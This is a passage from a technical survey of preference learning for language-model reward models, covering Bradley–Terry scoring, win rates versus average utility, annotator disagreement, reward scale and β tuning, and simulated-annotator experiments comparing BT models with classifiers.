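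They also looked for such reversals in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. From the answers to 1,519 multiple-choice questions, they estimated how much each political group favours each option and then varied how often each option served as an opponent. The win-rate order could change on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136. In half of the cases where the order could change, shifting less than 23% of the pool's probability from one option to another was enough to change it. These are simulated comparisons between survey options, so we can infer little from the 20% about how often chatbot answers would change places.

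Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the makeup of the pool depends partly on chance. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of A, B, C and each of two paraphrases of A, and annotators treat the paraphrases as equal to A. C's share falls to one fifth, and A overtakes B with a win rate of 54% against 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by the size of the region of response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate. A group of paraphrases then counts for little more than one response. The weights still depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity between responses.

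### Majority order, win rate and average utility

Neither the majority order nor the win rate takes account of how strongly people feel. Many would say that the best response is the one with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much a response is worth to a person. The same choices are compatible with very different utilities. In each case below, the three groups rank the responses exactly as before:

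| Group | Case 1: A, B, C | Case 2: A, B, C | Case 3: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 30% | 0, 3, 2 | −10, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 10% | 0, 1, 2 | −10, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 20 |
| Average | 6.0, 2.8, 2.0 | −2.2, 1.9, 1.1 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.9 |

In case 1, which comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, A has the highest average utility and wins every majority vote, but the BT loss still puts B first. In case 2, A seriously harms the 40% who dislike it, and B has the highest average utility. In case 3, a tenth of the annotators care so much about C that it has the highest average utility, although both the majority order and the win rate place it last.

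To illustrate the problem of a minority with strong preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. A reward model trained on users' choices learns to favor answers that leave the grants out. If leaving them out benefits 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 10 units each, users lose 1.2 units on average.

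A win rate converts each person's utilities into ranks before averaging. For one annotator, a response's rank can be written as the share of the pool it beats, with ties counted as half. The win rate is the average of this share over annotators. In the example, 60% of annotators rank A first and 40% rank it last, so its win rate is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.57. This figure is the same whether A mildly annoys the 40% or badly harms them. Ordering by win rate and ordering by average utility agree when people's departures from the average utility are independent random draws with the same distribution for every response, as in the noisy-evaluation account behind the BT model.

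A developer cannot tell from comparisons alone which case is real. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses, at least two types of annotator, and a smooth relationship between reward gaps and choices. The difficulty remains even when annotators make random errors. For example, suppose two populations follow the BT model. In the first, everybody has a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A over B. In the second, 70% have a gap of 1.79 in favour of A and 30% have a gap of 10 in favour of B. Both populations choose A 60% of the time, but the average gap is 0.41 in favour of A in the first and 1.75 in favour of B in the second.

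Average utility is also problematic because it requires a common unit for different people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues favour the average partly because alternatives, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, can depend on constants in each person's reward that choices don't reveal. Ranking by the average avoids those constants but still depends on the units. The BT model measures gaps in units of annotator noise, so a careful annotator gets more weight in the average than a hasty one, even if the careful annotator's preferences are no stronger.

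### The case for win rates and the case against

B has a reasonable claim to first place in the original example because everyone ranks it first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability and placing polarising responses lower. If a chatbot must give everybody the same answer, a broadly acceptable answer may be preferable to one that pleases 60% and gives the other 40% their worst option.

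Win rate is also the right target for some purposes. If a developer wants the response most likely to beat a random one from the pool, B is the correct choice because it wins 65% of the time, compared with 60% for A. Azar and colleagues deliberately chose this probability as their method's objective. Win rates also have the practical advantage that they can be estimated from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other rule that awards points by position in each person's ranking has this property, except rescaled versions of the Borda count.

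Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can cause problems, but giving more weight to extreme preferences can cause different ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The main objections to ranking by win rate are that the order depends on the pool and tends to favour bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones 1.0. The medium summary still has the highest win rate, but only narrowly, winning 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

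Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's share of wins against C falls from 90% to 30%. B's overall win rate then drops to 35%, and A comes first with 60%. Annotators paid to label thousands of responses have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers about politics might.

Gölz and colleagues, as reported by Halpern and colleagues, bound how much average utility a developer can lose in the worst case. They assume that each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the BT model with every difference in reward multiplied by η. Distortion is the highest attainable average reward divided by the average reward of the method's output, for the least favourable population that fits the data. When η is large, always returning the response with the best BT score has a worst-case distortion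 of at least about η and at most a multiple of η². No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The gap between BT's distortion and this limit shows that the BT loss does not make the best use of the comparisons, although worst-case results do not predict what will happen in practice.

A method called a maximal lottery reaches the limit of η/2. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that its pick wins at least half the time against any other way of choosing. When one response beats all others by majority, the lottery always picks that response, so it picks A in the example.

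### Cycles and unanimous choices

Lotteries are most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that three equally large groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response has an overall win rate of 50%, so the BT loss gives all three equal scores. Maximal agreement picks one of the three groups' orders, which tie because each matches 56% of annotations. A maximal lottery returns each response a third of the time.

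*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* presents a preference model that represents such cycles by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. The paper reports that this model captures cyclic preferences on which any BT reward model does no better than guessing. This result does not show how often real preferences over chatbot answers form cycles. A developer who needs one score per response still has to break any cycle somewhere.

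If every annotator is consistent and prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher win rate, so the BT loss orders the pair correctly when each response's score can be set freely. But a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) about rewards that are a weighted sum of features. For any of the usual convex losses, including the BT, hinge, squared and exponential losses, some population unanimously prefers one response to another, yet the trained reward model scores the rejected one higher.

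A small example shows how this happens. Let the two features be formality and the number of sources, and let four responses have these values:

| Response | Formality | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 10 |
| S | 3 | 50 |

Every annotator values each source at 0.04. For 60% of annotators, a unit of formality is worth 1, and for the other 40% it is worth −1. All of them prefer Q to P, and on every other pair 60% choose the more formal response. If all pairs are equally common, minimizing the BT loss gives formality a weight of about 0.26 and each source a weight of about −0.005, so P scores above Q.

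The 60–40 pairs cause the reversal. The best-fitting gap for each is 0.41, whether the responses differ by one unit of formality or three. A weight on formality alone would make the gaps involving S too large relative to the others. S also has by far the most sources, so a small negative weight on sources narrows those gaps and improves the overall fit, even though it worsens the fit on Q and P. Yet the majority's own weights, 1 and 0.04, would order every pair as most annotators do. The theorem does not cover the sigmoid and ramp losses, which are not convex.

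### Telling noise from lasting disagreement

Whether B, A, C is a mistake depends on why annotators disagree. If they share one true reward and make more errors on some pairs than on others, the reward model should recover the order A, B, C. If they want different things, ranking B first may be a fair compromise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices are not enough to identify the reason for disagreement. A 60–40 split between A and B can arise because everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses with some randomness, or because 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. It can also arise because some annotators have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose.

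Asking the same annotators again separates random choice from lasting disagreement. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer. Then

$$P(\text{two annotators differ}) - P(\text{one annotator differs on a repeat}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

With a 60–40 split, two annotators disagree 48% of the time. The split is pure noise if the same person also gives a different answer on 48% of repeats, and entirely lasting disagreement if people never change their answers. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are related only through that person's tastes, so annotators who remember their first answer will make noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

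Repeats still do not reveal how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues show one way to recover average rewards if a member of every annotator type labels every pair and each follows the BT model. Let Δ₁, …, Δₘ be the reward gaps of the m types. The odds that all of them choose the first response, against all of them choosing the second, are

$$\prod_{u=1}^m \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_m}$$

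The log-odds divided by m is therefore the average gap, and a developer can estimate it from unanimous labels alone, but this discards all other labels. For methods that train the language model directly, it has been proved that with more than three types, a loss from a broad class can guarantee the right policy only if it ignores labels on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these labels, if the developer knows which type each annotator belongs to.

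One experiment tested the unanimous-label method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because labels for each pair were redrawn until all three types agreed.

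Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information about annotators. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version the range is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that the first response wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

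Another version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. It can reproduce the choices in the three-response example exactly by giving A a 60% chance of scoring above B and C and a 40% chance of scoring below them. But the levels of B and C can shift up or down without changing any choice probability, so the mean scores remain arbitrary and do not measure average utility. The method can still show that annotators disagree about A.

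Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a public dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. The response text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for a Gaussian model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture exposed the conflict between the two standards, even though the data did not mark it.

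They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-level model did so in 32% of pairs when they used its mean, and in 13% when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Scoring by the bottom of the range penalises any response that divides annotators, which helps against harmful answers but would also lower A's score in the three-response example.

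## What is lost when the size of score differences is ignored

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it loses nothing if a reward model's score differences are the wrong size but the order is right. KL-regularised reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences, so the same errors make its policy worse. The table uses the earlier example of three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and equal probabilities under the reference model, with β = 1. It shows the optimal policy for the true rewards and for two other sets of scores in the same order. The objective is the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

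| Scores | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected true reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 (true rewards) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| 2, 1.8, 0 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.07 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 1.24 |

With the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0, training barely improves on the reference model. Best-of-N picks the same response under all three sets of scores, so with N = 4 its expected true reward is 1.79 in each case.

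### What retuning β can repair

The scores affect the optimal policy only through their gaps divided by β. The scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are the true rewards divided by ten, so lowering β to 0.1 gives exactly the policy for the true rewards. In general, if $\hat r = a\,r + b$ with $a > 0$, a penalty weight of aβ undoes the change. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that if β is fixed, the scores must equal the true reward plus a constant for each prompt to give the same policy. Developers tune β anyway, so a wrong common factor may require little more than extra tuning runs. However, small gaps also mean low reward variance, which can slow training.

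No value of β corrects uneven spacing. In the scores 2, 1.8 and 0, the first gap is one ninth of the second, while the true gaps are equal. With β = 0.2, the policy's odds of the best response over the middle one are the correct 2.7 to 1, but its odds of the middle one over the worst are about 8,100 to 1. With β = 1.8, the odds between the middle and worst responses are correct, but those between the best and middle ones are only 1.12 to 1. The best compromise, a β of about 1.05, gives an objective of only 1.24, so the uneven spacing removes almost a quarter of the attainable improvement over the reference model.

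A similar problem arises between prompts, because developers normally use one β for all of them. Suppose two prompts each have three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the second. The scores are evenly spaced on both prompts, but the first needs β = 1 and the second needs β = 0.1. The best single β gives an average objective of about 1.19, compared with 1.31 for the true rewards.

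### What noisy comparisons identify

If annotators never made mistakes, everyone would choose the response worth 2 over the one worth 1, and the one worth 1 over the one worth 0. All three sets of scores in the table fit these choices equally well, and more labels would not help to tell them apart. If annotators instead follow the BT model, they choose the better response in 73% of comparisons when the scores are 2 and 1 or 1 and 0, and in 88% when they are 2 and 0. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) converts these frequencies back into gaps of 1, 1 and 2. The size of a gap can therefore be inferred from how often annotators choose the worse response.

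In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study sequences of actions whose total reward is a discounted sum over steps. They prove that with Bradley–Terry noise of known strength and unlimited labels, comparisons of complete sequences determine each total up to a shared additive constant. Noiseless comparisons always leave a shared positive scale factor undetermined as well. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of sequence fragments cannot distinguish the step rewards from any increasing transformation of them that keeps zero at zero.

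Choices between gambles can reveal the spacing between rewards even when the choices are noiseless. Suppose a person chooses between getting the middle of three responses for certain and a gamble that gives the best response with probability q and the worst otherwise. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the person is indifferent at q = 0.5, and if they are 2, 1.8 and 0, the person is indifferent at q = 0.9. Skalse and colleagues build on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that such choices determine utilities up to an additive constant and a positive common factor. For a single prompt, KL-regularised training needs exactly this information, since retuning β compensates for the factor.

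Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on repeated labels for every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what BT training finds when the form is wrong. Let p be the true choice probability for a pair. Up to a constant, the expected BT loss is

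$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \sigma(r_1-r_2)\big)\Big]$$

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips with these probabilities. Training therefore looks for the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, and pairs that appear often count for more. If the BT model holds and the reward model is flexible enough, the minimum gives the exact choice probabilities, but only for pairs that occur in the data.

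### How fast Bradley–Terry rewards converge

With a finite number of labels, the predicted probabilities contain errors. The convergence theorem of Sun and colleagues bounds these errors for a neural network that reads an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. They measure the error by the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, with each logarithm capped at B so that one confident mistake cannot make it infinite. For a large number n of comparisons, this error is at most

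$$C\,B\,L\,\phi_n \log^2 n, \qquad \phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\gamma}{(1+\alpha)\gamma+d}}$$

Here C is a constant, L is the number of layers, and γ measures how smooth the true reward is. α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how rare near-certain choices are. The share of pairs on which one response wins with probability below t must be at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. The error falls as a power of n, faster for smoother rewards and more slowly for longer embeddings. The theorem also assumes a sparse network whose size grows at a suitable rate with n.

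The number of comparisons needed to shrink $\phi_n$ depends heavily on the embedding length d. With γ = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is 4/(4 + d), so halving $\phi_n$ takes four times as many comparisons if d = 4, and $2^{1025}$ times as many if d = 4,096, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The bound is therefore useless in practice for embeddings of this size. Real reward models may learn much faster, for example if the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding.

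Sun and colleagues then convert errors in probability into errors in reward gaps. Over most of the embedding space, the error in a choice probability is at most proportional to the square root of the bound above. The error in the gap is larger:

$$\text{error in gap} = \frac{\text{error in probability}}{q\,(1-q)}$$

Here q is between the true and predicted probabilities. The denominator comes from the slope of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/(p(1 − p)). This slope is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Predicting 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes the gap by 0.04, while predicting 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes it by 0.70.

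Sampling error in the probabilities is smaller near 0 and 1, which partly offsets this effect. With a hundred votes on one pair, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about 0.2 if the true split is even and about 1.0 if 99% of annotators prefer the same response.

An error on such a lopsided pair often does little harm, because the optimal policy rarely gives the worse response. It matters more when the pair helps determine how one of its responses compares with a third. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which the first response beats the second with probability 0.9801, and the second beats the third with probability 0.02. Under the BT model, the first then beats the third with probability 0.50. Raising the first probability by about two percentage points, to 0.9999, raises the last to 0.995.

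### Models that are better on different prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always select the best language model from ordinal comparisons alone. They define the best model as the one its developer prefers overall among those that training can reach.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both rank the answers to each prompt in the same way, so they produce identical comparison data. Any method that uses only this data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

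In an example with three prompts, the first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second model improves spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

The theorem matters only when a language model can't give the best answer to every prompt. Best-of-N makes no trade-off between prompts, because it selects a response to each one separately. KL-regularised training does make trade-offs, because its penalty on the average divergence acts like a limit shared by all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum also looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization and found that 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss than at the start. This is weak evidence for a conflict between prompts, because ordinary failures to generalise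 could produce the same pattern.

The proof also assumes that each label depends only on which answer is better. If annotators instead follow the BT model and label each pair many times, the size of each score gap can be estimated from how often each answer is preferred, so the two developers' data would differ. The theorem therefore applies to training on order alone. It applies to BT training only if BT gaps don't measure what the developer cares about.

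*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how large the loss can be. It treats a language model as choosing among m strategies learned in pretraining, without being able to tell every query apart. For any such model and any training method, there is a utility function for which training on unlimited, noiseless comparisons gives a result worse than the best attainable one by a factor of at least order √m. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much a typical reward model loses.

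Some strategies often lose by a little and sometimes win by a lot. For example, careful checking might make an answer slightly tedious on 80% of questions, lowering utility by 0.1 units each time, and prevent a wrong answer on the other 20%, raising utility by 1 unit each time. It would lose four comparisons in five but raise average utility by 0.12 units. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, and it preferred the answer that did not backtrack in a substantial majority of cases. Each choice may be reasonable, since both answers were correct, but training on these choices discourages backtracking, which helps on harder questions.

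A few numerical ratings can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps this loss within a constant factor, using a number of ratings that grows only as (log m)².

### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly annotators preferred one response to another by asking five of them how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one with the other, out of a fixed total budget. The annotators labelled more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic, and reported that each label took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum used money because five dollars are worth five times as much as one, while a rating of 5 on a five-point scale need not mean five times as good as a 1. They divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation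 to make them comparable across annotators, which assumes that all annotators have preferences of similar strength overall.

If w is the stated payment for replacing y with y′, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

The experiments compared the standard logistic version of direct preference optimization with the matching version, which resembles the squared loss of Azar and colleagues but replaces the fixed target with the stated payment.

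The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the model annotators preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% for payments and 33.33% for choices.

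In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels. Training on its exact score gaps gave a 50% higher mean reward than training only on the signs of those gaps, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on the signs alone did after more than 14,000. Human ratings contain errors, so exact gaps are the best case for numerical labels.

The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data. On held-out pairs, the model favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time when trained on payments and 51.1% when trained on choices. When each pair was weighted by its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%, but had a higher win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, at 5.9% compared with 3.8%. Training on payments shifted the model's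 mistakes towards pairs that mattered less, without making it noticeably better at ordering responses in general.

These results favour numerical labels over BT training on single choices. They do not compare BT training with a method that aims only for the right order, so they are not evidence for preferring the BT scale to such a method.

### Adding rewards, declining to answer and reporting confidence

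Scale also matters when a developer sums several rewards. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while response B scores 1 for each. A wins by 3 to 2. Tripling the safety scores doesn't change how the responses rank on either quality, but B then wins by 4 to 3. Changing the weight on safety can correct scores that are all off by the same factor, but it can't correct uneven spacing between them. If both reward models are trained with the BT loss, each model's scores are in units of the annotator noise for that quality. Safety scores will then have larger gaps if annotators agree more about safety, even if they don't consider it more important.

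The size of score differences also matters when adding up results over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences over all language models only if one equals the other times a positive factor, plus a constant for each prompt. The factor must be the same for every prompt, as in the earlier example with a single β.

A chatbot that can decline to answer also needs the size of score differences to be right. Suppose declining has a reward of 0, and an answer has a 70% chance of being useful, with a reward of 1, and a 30% chance of being harmful, with a reward of −5. The expected reward of answering is −0.8, so the chatbot should decline. If the reward model scores the harmful outcome −1 instead of −5, it still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the expected score of answering becomes 0.4, so the chatbot answers.

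A reward model's probabilities must be calibrated if they are used to report confidence. Suppose a developer sends a pair of responses to human reviewers whenever the reward model gives the higher-scoring response less than a 0.8 probability of being chosen. A score gap of 1.0 means a probability of 0.73, so reviewers see the pair. If all the scores were twice as large, the probability would be 0.88 and reviewers would not see it. A developer can use held-out choices to estimate and remove a scaling factor shared by all scores, but uneven spacing again needs a more flexible correction.

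### Doubts about the Bradley–Terry scale

These uses depend on the size of score differences, but the BT loss may not get those sizes right. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every annotator would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the BT model assigns both improvements about the same score gap. The gap reflects how predictable the choice is, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters.

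The way developers form pairs can make this worse. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response comes independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. The BT model then fits the choice probabilities exactly, and up to a constant the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources give to the response. A response that the strong model is ten times as likely to write scores 2.3, whether the two models differ in accuracy or only in habits of phrasing.

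The gaps also depend on the assumed noise distribution. If 73% of annotators agree on one pair and 99.9% agree on another, the second gap is 6.9 times the first under the BT model and 5.0 times under Thurstone's model with Gaussian errors. Choosing the wrong distribution therefore distorts the relative sizes of the gaps, which β cannot correct. Zhao and colleagues add that the noise assumption is mostly impossible to verify.

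Zhao and colleagues also consider annotators who choose the first response with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u$ is the utility itself rather than the exponential of a reward. If the two responses have utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for one query and 0.09 and 0.03 for another, the choice probability is 75% for both queries, although the difference in utility is ten times as large for the first. Comparisons therefore cannot show which query matters more, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under this model grows at least in proportion to $m$.

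Whitfill and Slocum's two empirical arguments against the BT scale are weak. First, they report that stated payments are more peaked than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, but the BT model specifies the distribution of errors on a given pair, not the distribution of gaps across different pairs. Second, they found that a model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% less squared error than a BT model trained on choices, partly because only the first model had learned from payments.

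Another problem is that typical datasets have only one label per pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, which implies a true score gap of 1.39. Azar and colleagues point out that a small sample can easily make such a preference look unanimous. With three labels, all three favour the first response 51% of the time. With one label, the sample is always unanimous, and it favours the wrong response 20% of the time.

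When annotators all prefer the same response in a pair, the BT loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the size of the fitted gaps depends partly on regularisation and training length as well as on the annotators. Pooling similar pairs can still recover the true preference frequencies if the convergence theorem's assumptions hold.

Even when finite scores minimise the BT loss, they may not be unique. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss has no unique minimiser if some response never appears in a comparison. Suppose annotators compare only the first two of the three responses in the opening example, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. Any score for the third response gives the same loss, but the optimal policy at β = 1 gives that response a probability of 9% if its score is 0 and 84% if its score is 4. The scores are similarly ambiguous when no chain of comparisons connects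 two groups of responses.

Hong and colleagues propose modeling the probability that a response is preferred to all others as proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Under their assumptions, this model has a unique best fit. To approximate it from pairwise data, they contrast each chosen response with the rejected one and with responses to unrelated prompts. The unrelated responses add information about poor responses that ordinary comparisons lack.

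The ambiguity also arises with an objective that counts only correctly ordered pairs. In the example with a missing response, a score of 4 also puts the third response in first place, and neither this objective nor the BT loss rules out that score. Both methods have to rely on features that the third response shares with responses that annotators compared.

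## Experiments with simulated annotators

Most of the mathematical results assume unlimited labels. When labels are limited, objectives can also differ in how much noise affects them, and only experiments can measure this. Human labels are poorly suited to such experiments because nobody knows the true reward behind them. Researchers therefore often use an existing reward model as a simulated annotator. They treat its scores as the true rewards and add some noise when it labels pairs, so they can check whether a new reward model has recovered the true order.

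### The set-up of the 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues used this method to compare the BT loss with win-probability classifiers. They generated responses with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and a version of each that they fine-tuned on answers by GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, Harmless and Helpful, each with about 42,000 training and 2,300 test prompts. Each model wrote 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

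An open-source reward model then labelled between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs. Its chance of choosing the better response was σ(kΔr), as in their model of annotators, with its own scores as the true rewards. Six values of k gave these shares of wrong labels:

| Skill k | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 37% | 33% | 28% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Helpful | 38% | 34% | 30% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

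Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2B to turn each prompt and response into a fixed embedding. They trained three reward models on these embeddings: a three-layer network with the BT loss, the same network as a classifier, and a LightGBM classifier made of decision trees. The two networks differ only in their objective, so comparing them separates the effect of the objective from the effect of using trees. The experiments took 12,960 runs, covering every combination of six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, three reward models, four label counts and five random seeds.

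With fixed embeddings, each run took less than 30 minutes on one processor core, which made so many runs practical. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), a position paper, recommends fixed embeddings for reward model research because the results take little computation to reproduce and are less sensitive to training settings. But developers usually train the whole language model together with its scoring layer, and the best loss for a small network on fixed embeddings may not be the best for training the whole model.

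To test a reward model, Sun and colleagues used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then scored the pick with the reward model that had made the labels. With 500 candidates, the pick falls in the top 1% of the tested model's scores 99% of the time, so the test measures how good that model's top-ranked responses are. It cannot detect a loss of scale, since best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores.

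The set-up also excludes real disagreement between annotators. All labels come from one shared reward, and the noise formula is the BT model with every reward gap multiplied by k, so the BT model's assumptions hold exactly. In the main comparison, both responses in a pair are random samples from the same language model, so the majority order and the win-rate order both match the true order. The results can show how well each objective learns that order from limited, noisy labels, but not which order it would learn if annotators had different preferences.

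### Bradley–Terry against classifiers

At the default skill of k = 1, the classifiers generally picked better responses than the BT network did. The classifier network performed about as well as LightGBM, so the advantage does not come from the decision trees. Two measures that use only order gave the same result, namely how often the pick was better than the median response and its percentile among all 500 responses.

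As the share of wrong labels rose, the classifiers lost less quality than the BT network. The BT network was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and was described as better or on a par at 14%. The classifiers were generally ahead at about 30% or more. Sun and colleagues tested no noise level between 14% and 28%, so the crossover lies in that range. Real annotators' error rates may well fall there too. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as in the earlier example, between 16% and 27% of their labels are wrong.

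The classifiers also led at every label count from 5,000 to 40,000, and they improved more steadily as labels were added. But the main version of this test used k = 1, where 28–30% of labels are wrong and the classifiers already lead, so it does not show that classifiers need fewer labels when the labels are accurate.

The size of these differences is hard to judge because Sun and colleagues present them in charts with error bars, without a table of values or significance tests. The longer version of their paper repeats the experiments on prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, with similar results. The same reward model served as the simulated annotator for Helpful and these two datasets, which make up three of the four tested. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

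### Why noise might favour the classifier

It is surprising that the BT network loses at all in a simulation where the BT model is exactly right. Sun and colleagues explain this by the variance of what each method has to predict. If P(i beats j) is the probability that response i beats response j, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{i,j}\big[P(i \text{ beats } j)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[P(i \text{ wins})\big] + \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathrm{Var}_j\big[P(i \text{ beats } j)\big]$$

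The left side is the variance of the BT model's target, and the first term on the right is the variance of the classifier's target. The classifier's target varies less, which in their view makes it easier to learn.

This argument seems to treat signal as noise. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 1/4, and any part of this that the target does not explain is noise. If annotators never make mistakes, the pair determines the label, so the BT target explains all of the variance. A single response's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12, so the classifier's target explains only a third of the label's variance. This helps explain why the BT network does better on clean labels, but not why the classifier does better on noisy ones.

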